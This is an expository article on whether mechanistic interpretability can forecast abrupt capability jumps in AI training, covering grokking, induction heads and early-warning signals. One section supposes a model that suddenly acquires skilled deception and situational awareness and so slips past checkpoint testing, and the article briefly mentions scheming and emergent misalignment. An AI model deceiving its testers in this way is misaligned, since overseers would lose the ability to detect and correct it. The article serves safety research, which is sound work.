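# Forecasting sudden capability jumps from phase changes inside AI models

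## Nanda's proposal and the reasoning behind it

Mechanistic interpretability is research that reverse-engineers the computations inside a trained neural network. Many researchers in the field hope that this work will make advanced AI less dangerous. Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), written while Nanda worked at the AI company Anthropic, collects 19 arguments for how it could do so. The 17th is headed "Forecasting discontinuities". A capability discontinuity is a jump in what a model can do that people would not have expected from the earlier trend. Nanda's entry also covers jumps in alignment, meaning how well a model's aims match what its developers want.

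In a one-sentence entry, Nanda writes that someone who understands what is going on inside a model can "predict how likely we are to see discontinuities in alignment/capabilities", and may be able to detect one during training or before deployment.

Estimating the chance of a jump and detecting one are separate tasks that differ in difficulty. Estimation means judging beforehand, from a model or only a plan to train one, how probable a jump is and what kind it would be. This requires some theory of which abilities arrive abruptly. Detection requires a measurement that registers a change inside the model. It is worth doing only where it beats an ordinary test of behaviour, either because the internal change comes earlier or because nobody thought to test for the ability. A precursor is an internal structure that forms before the capability it supports can be seen in behaviour, and the lead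 time is the training time between a warning and the jump it warns of. Finding a precursor retrospectively, on a finished run whose outcome is known, is much easier than using one prospectively, with the forecast fixed before the outcome is observed.

The second entry on the list, "Better prediction of future systems", is closely related. The hope is to find something like scientific laws of how networks work and how they change with scale. Nanda's example is the abrupt appearance of induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns in text, which suggests that models may gain capabilities rapidly during training. When a small discussion group that Nanda ran scored the entries out of ten, the second entry ranked seventh and the 17th ranked eleventh. The rankings carry little weight, since Nanda called the scores "very off-the-cuff hot takes" and later estimated that the whole post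 took one to three hours to write. The list includes forecasting as a possible use of interpretability but offers no method for it.

### Training, circuits and phase changes

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, together with simple arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Training sets the parameters. It starts from random values, then repeatedly feeds the network an example, measures the error in the output, called the loss, and nudges each parameter in the direction that would have reduced it. Each nudge depends on the gradient, which is how steeply the loss changes as that parameter changes. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda compared the process with evolution, because trillions of small nudges produce something intricate and nothing favours a result that people can understand.

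Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. Interpretability researchers look inside a checkpoint for circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Nanda said on the AI safety podcast AXRP in 2023 that the core of the field is to take a single checkpoint and understand it, even at great effort. In his own work on small networks, he first tried to understand the final network, and the story of its training then "just fell out". A forecaster would have to work forward from earlier checkpoints, without the finished network.

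A phase change is a short stretch of training in which a model's performance on some task, or a structure inside it, changes much faster than before or after. The loss curve for that task looks like a reversed S, with a plateau, a steep fall and then another plateau. Nanda deliberately gave no stricter definition and preferred to recognise a phase change on sight. That is reasonable in exploratory work, but it leaves open how steep the fall must be for a forecast of a phase change to count as correct.

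A capability can jump during training, between checkpoints of one model, or with model size, when a larger finished model can do something that smaller ones cannot. Researchers call abilities of the second kind emergent, and they dispute whether the jumps are real. Nanda connected the two kinds of jump by noting that a smaller model trained on more data can outperform a larger one trained on less. Size and training are then partly interchangeable, so a larger model may have passed a phase change that a smaller one never reached. He offered this as a natural extension of his argument and did not test it.

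### Why a circuit might form abruptly

Nanda made the argument in August 2022, in an analysis of grokking, the sudden generalisation of a network long after it has fitted its training examples. The argument starts from circuits whose parts are useful only together. In an induction circuit, one component records which token (a word or piece of a word) came just before each position in the text. Another component uses those records to find what followed the current token last time. While both are rough, improving either one barely lowers the loss, so the gradients on both are weak. As one gets better, improving the other lowers the loss more, so the gradient on the other grows. This strengthens the gradient on the first in turn, and progress accelerates until the circuit is complete.

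A system with only two parameters, a and b, can show the effect. (The algebra is an illustration and does not come from Nanda.) Let the loss be ½(1 − ab)², which reaches zero when ab equals 1. Training then changes a at the rate b(1 − ab) and b at the rate a(1 − ab), so each grows in proportion to the other. If both start at 0.01, their product u = ab follows du/dt = 2u(1 − u), which gives an S-shaped curve. The product reaches one half at time 4.6 and climbs from 10% to 90% in 2.2 units of time. At time 2.3 the loss has fallen by only about 2%, but a and b have each grown tenfold. Someone tracking a and b would see steady exponential growth by then and could work out roughly when the loss would fall. This is the appeal of forecasting from internals, but the forecaster must already know to measure a and b, and must know the value of their product at which the loss reaches zero.

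If a and b both started at exactly zero, they would stay there. Nanda saw the same puzzle in real circuits and considered three explanations. Each part might first have been useful for something else, as biologists suppose for the parts of the eye. Random changes during training might happen to produce a half-formed circuit. Or the random starting values might already contain faint versions of the parts, which training then amplifies. A two-layer network forms an induction circuit even on a task built from random tokens with one stretch repeated, where neither part of the circuit helps on its own. This is evidence that the first explanation is incomplete. Nanda thought such a complicated circuit was unlikely to arise by chance and favoured the third explanation. This matters for forecasting because a circuit that grows from faint beginnings leaves something to measure throughout training,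 whereas one that arises by chance gives no warning.

### Smooth curves made of small jumps

A large model's loss usually falls smoothly, though one might expect visible steps if circuits form through phase changes. Nanda argued that this is because the overall loss averages over very many circuits, each of which goes through its phase change at a different time.

His clearest example is a one-layer network that adds two five-digit numbers. The answer has six digits, so the loss splits into six parts, each with its own phase change, and the total loss shows only a series of small bumps. With 15-digit numbers, Nanda counted 16 phase changes. The result is mixed for forecasters because the abrupt changes recurred across runs but the order in which the digits improved varied, although the first two digits of the answer tended to lead. A different small network had to learn ten patterns of equal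 complexity, and its ten phase changes happened at about the same time, which suggests that the difficulty of a piece may be related to when the network learns it.

Eric Michaud and colleagues formalized the idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They assume that a network learns in discrete pieces, or quanta, and acquires them in order of how often they are useful. Suppose the k-th piece is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. A network that has acquired the first n pieces still incurs loss from all the pieces it lacks, and these add up to an excess loss roughly proportional to 1/n^α. This is a smooth power law like those researchers observe when they scale models up. The curve is smooth even though the network acquires each piece all at once, because any one rare piece reduces the total loss too little to notice.

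However, the total would also look smooth if every ability grew gradually, so the overall curve doesn't show which account is right. To find out, researchers have to break the curve into parts, which is easy for the digits of a sum but hard for the abilities of a language model.

### What abrupt change would mean for safety testing

Nanda was concerned about dangerous capabilities such as deception and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including that people are training or testing it. Suppose developers test successive checkpoints for attempts to deceive. This can work if the model first deceives badly, because a clumsy attempt is a warning. It fails if the model goes from making no attempts to lying better than any human within a short stretch of training, because tests before that stretch find nothing and tests after it are no longer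 reliable. This is the case in which a precursor inside the model would be valuable.

Nanda called the whole line of thought "highly speculative" and acknowledged that it was after seeing the results that he arrived at the claim that all circuits go through phase changes. He thought grokking itself was probably not relevant to large models, because it appears when a network sees a limited set of examples repeatedly, and large language models rarely see the same data twice. He also noted that a dangerous capability might rest on many circuits, in which case it could still develop gradually.

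The last of these is the most serious, because it follows from the argument's own premises. If many small jumps add up to a smooth loss, they will also add up to smooth growth in any ability that draws a little on each of many circuits. An ability would still appear abruptly if it depended on only a few circuits, or if it failed completely until the last of many was in place. We can't tell from the reasoning about composed circuits which of these descriptions fits deception.

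### Segerie's critique and the replies

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, went through Nanda's list entry by entry in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). On prediction, he mainly criticized the second entry, and his appendix applies mostly the same criticisms to "Forecasting discontinuities".

Segerie argued that interpretability had not discovered the rapid gain in Nanda's own example. Researchers found it by measuring the loss regularly during training and testing whether the model could copy a random series of tokens, which it could do only later in training. Examining the model's internals showed only that the gain coincided with the appearance of induction heads. Segerie said interpretability generally explained phenomena after others had found them, as with grokking, and asked whether anyone knew of a counterexample.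 He added that there were easier ways to foresee what future systems would do, such as reading new conference papers. The image generator DALL-E 2 could not spell words correctly, but two months later its rival Imagen could, and no one had examined the internals of either model.

The point about conference papers is relevant to which abilities the next generation of systems will have, but hardly relevant to whether a capability is about to jump in a particular training run. The point about the order of discovery is harder to answer, but researchers can measure a change in behaviour before they discover the internal change, even when the internal change came first in training. Whether it did, and by how much, has to be settled case by case.

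In a reply to Segerie's post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to judging new science by uses that people can already describe, since nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before understanding it. He considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning and thought that was reason enough to recommend it, though he agreed that junior researchers were probably overweighting it. In another reply, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described interpretability as a bet on new "affordances", meaning ways of working with a model that others could use to build or improve safety techniques. He thought it was very hard to predict which ones would emerge. He had also become somewhat less excited about working out the circuits for algorithmic tasks by hand. When Nanda later reviewed his own list, he wrote that he largely agreed with both replies.

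Neither reply gives the counterexample Segerie asked for. Both defend the research as a whole but do not refute his claim about forecasting. Segerie later reviewed his critique and softened several of his other conclusions, but he kept this one, writing that, to his knowledge, interpretability still had not reliably predicted future systems.

### Nanda's position since 2025

Nanda had already distinguished the goals of forecasting and interpretability in 2023. He told AXRP that scaling laws, the regular curves relating a model's loss to its size and training data, plausibly help with forecasting, while interpretability is important for finding out what is going on inside a model. He also thought it plausible that real success at interpretability would lead to good forecasts.

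By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda no longer saw a realistic path to understanding models fully, though researchers had found useful things inside them. He described this change in his view as a move from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". It weakens estimation more than detection, because judging that no jump is coming requires something close to a complete account of the model, while an alarm can work with one well-chosen measurement.

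In December 2025, the interpretability team that Nanda leads at Google DeepMind set out its new direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and a companion piece on how such research can help. The companion piece proposes finding out whether a model that misbehaved was scheming or confused, supporting other kinds of safety work, monitoring models for harmful actions, and using model internals to steer training. It doesn't list forecasting capability jumps, but the team calls its list of research areas incomplete and invites other proposals, so the omission doesn't mean the team rejects the idea. The team also recommends probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes could in principle be run on every checkpoint to detect sudden internal changes, but the team discusses them as monitors of misbehaviour.

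The same team also omits toy models and tiny language models from the settings it recommends for open-ended study, because findings from them may be quirks that do not generalise to the most advanced models. Most of Nanda's 2022 evidence for abrupt circuit formation came from such models. The main exceptions were induction heads, which appear in language models of up to 13 billion parameters, and DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, which came to represent many chess concepts around training step 32,000.

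## Grokking: a sudden jump with gradual change underneath

The best-understood toy model behind Nanda's argument is a network that adds two numbers. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, and they could see it from test accuracy alone. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside such a network before test accuracy jumps.

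The task was addition modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any sum of 113 or more, so 50 + 80 makes 17. The network was a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, but with only one layer. Its attention heads combine information about the two numbers, and a block of 512 neurons processes the result. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest. Training ran for 40,000 epochs (full passes through the training pairs) with weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so favours solutions that work with small parameters.

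Training accuracy soon reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low. Only after about 10,000 epochs did test accuracy climb to nearly 100%.

### How the network adds

The fully trained network turns addition into rotation. It represents each number as a point on several circles. On circle k, the number a sits at the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113, so adding 1 always turns the point by the same angle, and adding 113 returns it to its starting position. In the main run, the network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies.

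The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle. Its attention heads and neurons then combine the two numbers by a school trigonometric identity. With x for the angle of the first number and y for the angle of the second, it reads:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

A matching identity gives the sine. For each candidate answer c, the last part of the network rotates each circle back by the angle w_k·c and adds the results, so the score of c is the sum of cos(w_k(a+b−c)) over the five frequencies.

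If the five circles have equal weight, the right answer to 50 + 80, which is 17, scores 5. Here a+b−c is 113, so every circle makes a whole number of turns and each cosine is 1. For 18, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2. One circle would not be enough, because on circle 14 alone the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, almost the same as 17. On circle 35, 25 scores −0.99, and its total over all five circles is only about 1.4.

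Nanda and colleagues checked this account with ablations, deleting or replacing parts of the computation and measuring the loss again. Removing any one key frequency from the network's output made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the rest was only adding noise. They also restricted the neurons' activity to the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, and the loss halved. When they kept everything but those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing all 113 answers with equal probability. Four more training runs from different random starting values produced the same algorithm, with three or four key frequencies each.

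### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues had the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was in place at earlier points in training. To do this, they used progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden jump in performance and are causally linked to it. The idea came from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022). Nanda and colleagues built two such measures from their ablations.

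Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the output. It measures how well the network would do using the rotation algorithm alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. Removing these five frequencies barely affects a memorised solution, which spreads over all frequencies, but it stops the rotation algorithm from working. A rise in excluded loss therefore means the network increasingly relies on the algorithm, even for pairs it has memorised.

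In the main run, these measures divide training into three phases. The first, memorisation, lasts until epoch 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fall together while restricted loss stays high, so the network is fitting its training examples without using the key frequencies.

Circuit formation lasts from epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400. Training loss and test loss stay flat, while excluded loss rises, restricted loss begins to fall, and the sum of the squared parameters shrinks. The network is moving from the memorised solution to the rotation algorithm, probably because weight decay favours the solution with smaller parameters.

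The jump comes in the cleanup phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. Excluded loss levels off, the squared parameters drop sharply, and test loss suddenly falls. The circuit already exists by then, but the memorised solution has kept test performance low. That solution produces noise on unseen pairs and, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, badly hampers the general algorithm until weight decay removes it. Accuracy with only the key frequencies left in improves before ordinary test accuracy does, which confirms that the network had the capability before ordinary tests could show it.

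### Whether the measures could have given a forecast

The internal change came first, with excluded loss starting to rise about 8,000 epochs before test loss began to fall. However, Nanda and colleagues established this after the run had finished. Both progress measures require the key frequencies, which they read off the final network, and these frequencies differ from run to run. One of the other runs used 40, 44 and 53, and another used 2, 9, 19 and 31.

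In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues suggest a way to compute excluded loss without first knowing which frequencies the network uses. They calculate it separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and take the largest value, which they found gives broadly similar curves. Anyone who knew from an earlier network that the algorithm uses rotations could apply this version to a new network while it trained. This is the most favourable reading of the experiment for a forecaster, because the slow work of reverse engineering is done only once. In a run without weight decay, the network never generalised and excluded loss never rose, which hints that an alarm based on this measure would avoid false positives. But Nanda and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold and test it on new runs.

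The alarm also couldn't be used to predict when the jump would happen. The five runs differed only in their random starting values, and all finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but they formed their circuits and cleaned up at different times. In the earlier two-parameter example, the forecaster knew the value at which the loss would reach zero. Here, nobody knew the equivalent value, which is how strong the circuit must be to outcompete the memorised solution. Nanda and colleagues say they "lack a general notion of criticality" and so cannot predict the timing.

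They also tracked the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to see how far the network's parameters concentrate on a few frequencies. It can be computed without knowing which frequencies matter. It rises slowly until cleanup and then steeply during the jump, so it confirms the change but gives little warning of it. The total size of the parameters is even easier to measure. It fell during circuit formation in the main run, but *ILDR* (2026), a paper on early detection of grokking, notes that the shift in parameter size typically comes at or after the transition.

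It is also unclear how well the measures carry over to other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) applied restricted loss to modular subtraction and found it much higher than the network's ordinary loss, because the network also relied on frequencies outside the key set. Even for addition, later work reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that different training settings can lead a network to learn a different mechanism, so a warning system designed around one mechanism could miss another.

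The share of pairs used for training gives some indication beforehand of whether a jump is likely. With 10% or 20% of the pairs, the network did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. With 30% to 50% it grokked, and with 60% or more it generalised straight away. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising becomes more demanding as the number of examples grows, while the general algorithm does not, so beyond some amount of data the algorithm is the less demanding solution. That explains why more data favours generalising, but they found the boundaries between these outcomes by trying each setting.

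The same result is a reason for caution about the 8,000 epochs of warning, which lasted so long partly because a memorised solution was masking a circuit that already worked. With plentiful data, this masking doesn't happen, and training and test loss fall together. Large language models usually have plentiful data, so a circuit forming in one would probably show in its behaviour sooner.

### Hidden progress in a simpler problem

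Barak and colleagues had studied a task in which the network does not memorise a solution first. The input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of k of them, whose positions the network has to find. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. The product over any wrong set is uncorrelated with the answer, so a guess with two of the three positions right predicts no better than one with none right. During training, error stays at chance level for a long time and then drops suddenly.

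Barak and colleagues attribute the sudden success to a slight difference in the gradient between relevant and irrelevant positions, which is present at the start and which training amplifies. Blind search could also produce a sudden success, but then some runs would succeed very early, and they saw none that did in a million trials. They also found that the time to success depended mostly on the network's starting values and little on which examples it drew. In a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums together, the gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, so the weights reinforce each other as in the two-parameter example. For k of at least 3, Barak and colleagues proved that such a network spends nearly all its time before success with an error of 49% or more, where guessing gives 50%.

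Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as a function of the network's state that predicts the time to success. This definition is stricter than the one Nanda and colleagues adopted, and restricted and excluded loss have not been shown to meet it. Barak and colleagues tried measuring the largest change in any single weight since training began. This measure climbs steadily while the error is flat, looks different when the network trains on pure noise, and can be computed without knowing the right positions. They called these investigations preliminary and did not use the measure to forecast when a particular run would succeed.

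### Measures that need no known circuit

A measure that doesn't require a known circuit would be far more useful for large models, because nobody knows the circuits behind most of the capabilities that matter for safety. Nanda and colleagues hoped researchers could find such measures by using small, well-understood networks as test beds.

One candidate is the local learning coefficient, which describes how flat the loss is around a given parameter setting. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics concerned with models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings behave alike. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the coefficient. For a single parameter w, λ is 1/2 if the loss is w² and 1/4 if the loss is w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom. A low λ means that many small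 changes to the parameters barely change the loss, and in this sense the solution is simple. For a real network, researchers estimate λ by sampling nearby settings and measuring how much higher their loss is on average.

The theory also gives a reason to expect jumps. A Bayesian learner with n examples favours, to a good approximation, the solution with the smallest value of nL + λ log n, where L is the loss per example and λ is the solution's coefficient. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a λ 10 higher. The learner favours the simple solution until n reaches about 9,100, then switches to the complex one. The formula can predict when this switch happens only if the loss and λ of both solutions are already known. Ordinary training is also not Bayesian inference, so the switch is an analogy for what happens in a network.

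*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the coefficient during the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters and a smaller model that learned linear regression. The researchers did not study grokking. They marked a boundary between stages wherever the coefficient's curve levelled off, which gave five stages in each model. Most of the stages matched changes they could identify by other means. In the language model, for example, the third and fourth stages coincided with the two steps in which an induction circuit forms. They found no significant change matching the fifth stage of either model, so a boundary does not prove that the model has gained a capability.

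This method detects changes after the fact, because Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve before looking for plateaus, and a plateau is hard to recognise until it has ended. They describe the coefficient as an "unsupervised" alternative to progress measures because it can reveal a change that nobody yet understands, but someone must then find out what the change was. The coefficient's direction of movement doesn't identify the change, since it rose in some stages and fell in others. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judged the evidence for the coefficient largely retrospective and said that nobody had yet used it to predict a transition before it happened.

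Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer proposed a signal that takes less compute in a 2026 preprint, and one of them explained it in the post *early warning signals for capabilities during training*. They choose a set of probe examples and record the network's loss on each one over a sliding window of training steps. They then calculate the covariance matrix of these losses, which measures how they vary together. A new capability should affect many examples at once, so their losses should begin to fluctuate in step before the average loss falls noticeably. The matrix's eigenvalues give the strength of each shared pattern of fluctuation, and the signal is the variance of those eigenvalues, called the spectral heat capacity. If four patterns each have eigenvalue 1, the spectral heat capacity is zero. If one grows to 3.7 and the others shrink to 0.1, it is about 2.4. A related quantity, the participation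 ratio, indicates how many patterns are active.

The signal worked without tuning in almost all of Hennick and Corlouer's settings, which included grokking, induction heads and emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad data makes a model misbehave broadly. Nearly all of these transitions were already known. Hennick and Corlouer reproduced each one, located it, and checked where the signal had spiked relative to it. The signal can be computed during training, which is an advantage over restricted loss, but this test was retrospective. They report neither a lead time nor a false-alarm rate. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, set out to fill that gap with scored forecasts, some of them on grokking runs.

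The method could raise false alarms because, as a reader of the post pointed out, losses might also start moving together when a network learns a skill gradually. It also can't detect a capability that none of the probe examples calls on. The physics behind the method suggests that some transitions may come without warning. When a system loses stability gradually, its fluctuations become larger and slower before the transition. But a system can also drop from one stable state into another that was stable all along, without those fluctuations. The post's author thinks training can involve both kinds of transition, though in the second kind the signal may still detect the network starting to move in its new direction.

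Other recent work on grokking has come closer to a proper test. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) sets an explicit rule for the onset of its geometric signal, which must exceed both ten times its early baseline and an absolute floor. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports both lead time and false alarms on held-out test runs. Networks that never grokked also produced high readings, so the alarm had to depend on a sustained relative rise. Only five of the held-out runs grokked and twelve did not, which is too few to estimate an error rate precisely.

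## Induction heads: a phase change in language models and attempts to forecast it

Induction heads form abruptly in ordinary language models, so they are a better guide than grokking to how much warning a developer could expect. Unlike in grokking, no memorised solution hides the circuit once it works.

### How the circuit works

An induction circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later appears again. The earlier head, called the previous-token head, marks B's position as preceded by A. When the model reaches the second A, the later head, called the induction head, finds that position and copies B into the prediction.

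The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occur together in the training data. Researchers therefore test for induction heads by showing a model a sequence of random tokens twice. During the second copy, they measure how much attention each head gives to the token that followed the current one in the first copy.

### The jump in in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They studied in-context learning, a model's improvement at prediction as it reads more of a text. They measured it by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th.

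Early in training, the difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, it rose to about 0.4 nats, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The final value was nearly the same in a two-layer model and the largest one.

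Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to show as a small bump in the total loss curve. Olsson and colleagues also looked at which predictions changed in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The models got better at predicting names that had already appeared, but worse at predicting the "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A one-layer model, which has no earlier layer to hold a previous-token head, never formed induction heads or gained much in-context learning.

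To test whether the circuit causes the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An attention head finds positions by comparing a query with a "key" at each position. In their "smeared key" models, each head could mix a position's key with the key of the position before it, so a single layer no longer needed a separate previous-token head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. In small models made only of attention layers, removing heads one at a time showed that almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads.

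The evidence for large models is weaker, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge. They did no ablations on their full-scale models and had only about 15 checkpoints of each, with the number of training steps mostly doubling from one checkpoint to the next. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is a single doubling, so it contained about one checkpoint, too few to show whether the heads or the improvement came first. The heads and the improvement might also share a cause. Perhaps a model first learns to combine heads across layers during this window, and induction heads are one of several results.

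Later work narrowed the claim. In-context learning often means, more specifically, the ability to learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this ability in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that it depends mainly on function-vector heads, which encode the task the examples illustrate. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the main function-vector heads impaired this ability about as little as removing random heads.

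Yin and Steinhardt also examined checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. Induction heads appeared abruptly at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads strengthened gradually from around step 16,000. Accuracy on the example tasks began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared, then kept climbing slowly. The more useful ability therefore grew without a jump comparable to the one in the use of repeated text. Because many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction may help models develop the later mechanism.

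### Gradual parts behind the abrupt change

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) examined the jump in a two-layer network small enough to retrain many times. Each input showed two labelled images from different classes, then a third image from one of those classes for the network to label. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the network had to get the answer from the context. It first learned to guess between the two labels shown, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a while and then rose abruptly to 99.99%.

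Several induction heads formed, and their contributions added up. The strongest achieved 98% accuracy alone, and the others achieved about the same without it. Barez and colleagues take this to mean that gradual changes in individual heads can add up to an abrupt overall change. That can't be the whole explanation, because the loss still fell abruptly when Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one head in its second layer.

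They based their explanation on a technique they call clamping, which holds part of the computation in its finished form from the start of training so that the model only has to learn the rest. When they supplied perfect attention to the previous token, the jump remained almost unchanged. The loss curve became smooth only when they left a single part to learn, such as matching the current token to earlier ones or copying the answer. They concluded that the previous-token step, the matching and the copying would each develop smoothly alone but interact to produce a jump, as a and b did in the two-parameter example.

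This limits what a forecaster can infer from the previous-token head. With more image classes the model learned the matching step more slowly, with more labels it learned the copying step more slowly, and either change delayed the jump. A well-formed previous-token head shows that one of the three parts is in place, but the time left before the jump depends on how hard the other two are to learn.

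The earlier part of the circuit is still the most promising place to look for a warning, because induction heads appear together with the capability and so only confirm the jump. In the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, attention to the previous token began to rise in the relevant first-layer heads at around step 6,500, while the induction heads and in-context learning came between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Before step 6,500, the heads that would later make up the circuit had already begun to pass information to one another, without any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. But Hoogland and colleagues identified those heads by their role in the finished circuit, so this finding was also retrospective.

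### A forecast from the training plan

A developer can estimate when induction heads will form without looking inside the model at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with different batch sizes (B, the number of texts in each training update) and context sizes (C, the number of tokens in each text). They fitted this equation for the number of updates U before induction heads begin to form:

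U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

With batches of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, the equation gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Across all settings tested, the predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and runs with different random starting values gave similar times. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, which suggests that a developer could estimate when the jump will occur by training a small model first.

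Aoyama and colleagues could also tell when no jump would come, based on how often a token recurs within a text and how reliably the same token follows it each time. In artificial text where the next token repeated only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. Where tokens recurred at 10% of positions, the heads formed when the next token repeated at least 30% of the time.

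The timing of induction heads does not seem to depend on any special batch of training text. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training samples that contributed most to the heads were spread evenly throughout training. The heads kept developing even when 95% of the samples were masked during the window in which heads normally emerge. Watching the data for a trigger would therefore give no warning.

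However, Aoyama and colleagues fitted their equation to finished runs, so the high correlation shows how well it describes those runs and does not test a forecast. The equation also may not carry over to other tasks. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) found that longer contexts delayed the jump on a task of recalling paired items, whereas Aoyama and colleagues found that they brought it forward in ordinary text. Longer stretches of ordinary text contain more repetition to learn from but also make the right item harder to find, and the net effect depends on the task. Zucchet and colleagues showed mathematically that in a simplified model, the plateau before the jump grows in proportion to context length. In a fuller transformer, the relationship was still a power law but had different exponents, so the theory gives the form of a forecast, but its numbers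 have to be measured in experiments.

### A forecast from inside the model

The equation gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. In a manuscript dated July 2026, Howe tried to predict how such runs would differ, training 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with identical settings but different random seeds. Howe counted the capability as present once repeating a random sequence lowered a model's loss on it by at least 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations. Howe's alarm went off when a first-layer head's previous-token score, which measures how strongly the head attends to the previous token, reached 0.10.

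The models jumped between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm and jump times had a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would mean that the alarms came in exactly the same order as the jumps. The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to the jump. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, and in at least one run it came after the jump. Howe found almost no correlation (−0.03) between early improvement in copying, measured from behaviour, and the timing of the jumps.

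This is direct evidence that an internal measurement can give a warning that ordinary tests do not. But the differences it predicted were modest: the slowest model took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. Someone who knew the usual range could have placed any jump within 1,750 steps. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and the other 15 all jumped inside it.

Howe also trained 15 models that could not develop the capability, either because the language they were trained on contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. Without runs like these, nobody can tell whether an alarm responds to the coming capability or goes off at some point in every run.

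Howe then fixed the rule that the jump would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and applied it to new runs. All ten jumps fell inside this interval in a test with a wider model and less repetition in the language, as did nine of ten in a test with a new artificial language. Neither test produced a false alarm in its three blocked runs. These were fully prospective forecasts, although the record that the rule came first is in Howe's own public repository, not an independent registry.

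### Where the forecasts failed

The alarm worked partly because a previous-token head was useful for little besides induction in the original language. Howe therefore built a language in which the next token also depended on the previous one, so that such a head was useful by itself. As Howe had predicted, the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction could not develop. In those runs the head, though part of the induction circuit, was serving another purpose.

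Howe repaired the alarm by also requiring early signs of copying in the model's behaviour at the same evaluation as the previous-token score. The combined signal gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the ten runs that developed induction, it ranked the jumps perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The behavioural sign was not reliable alone either, since it briefly appeared too early in two of those ten runs. The repaired alarm also depends on a test of the capability itself, so it would not work for a capability that nobody had thought to test for.

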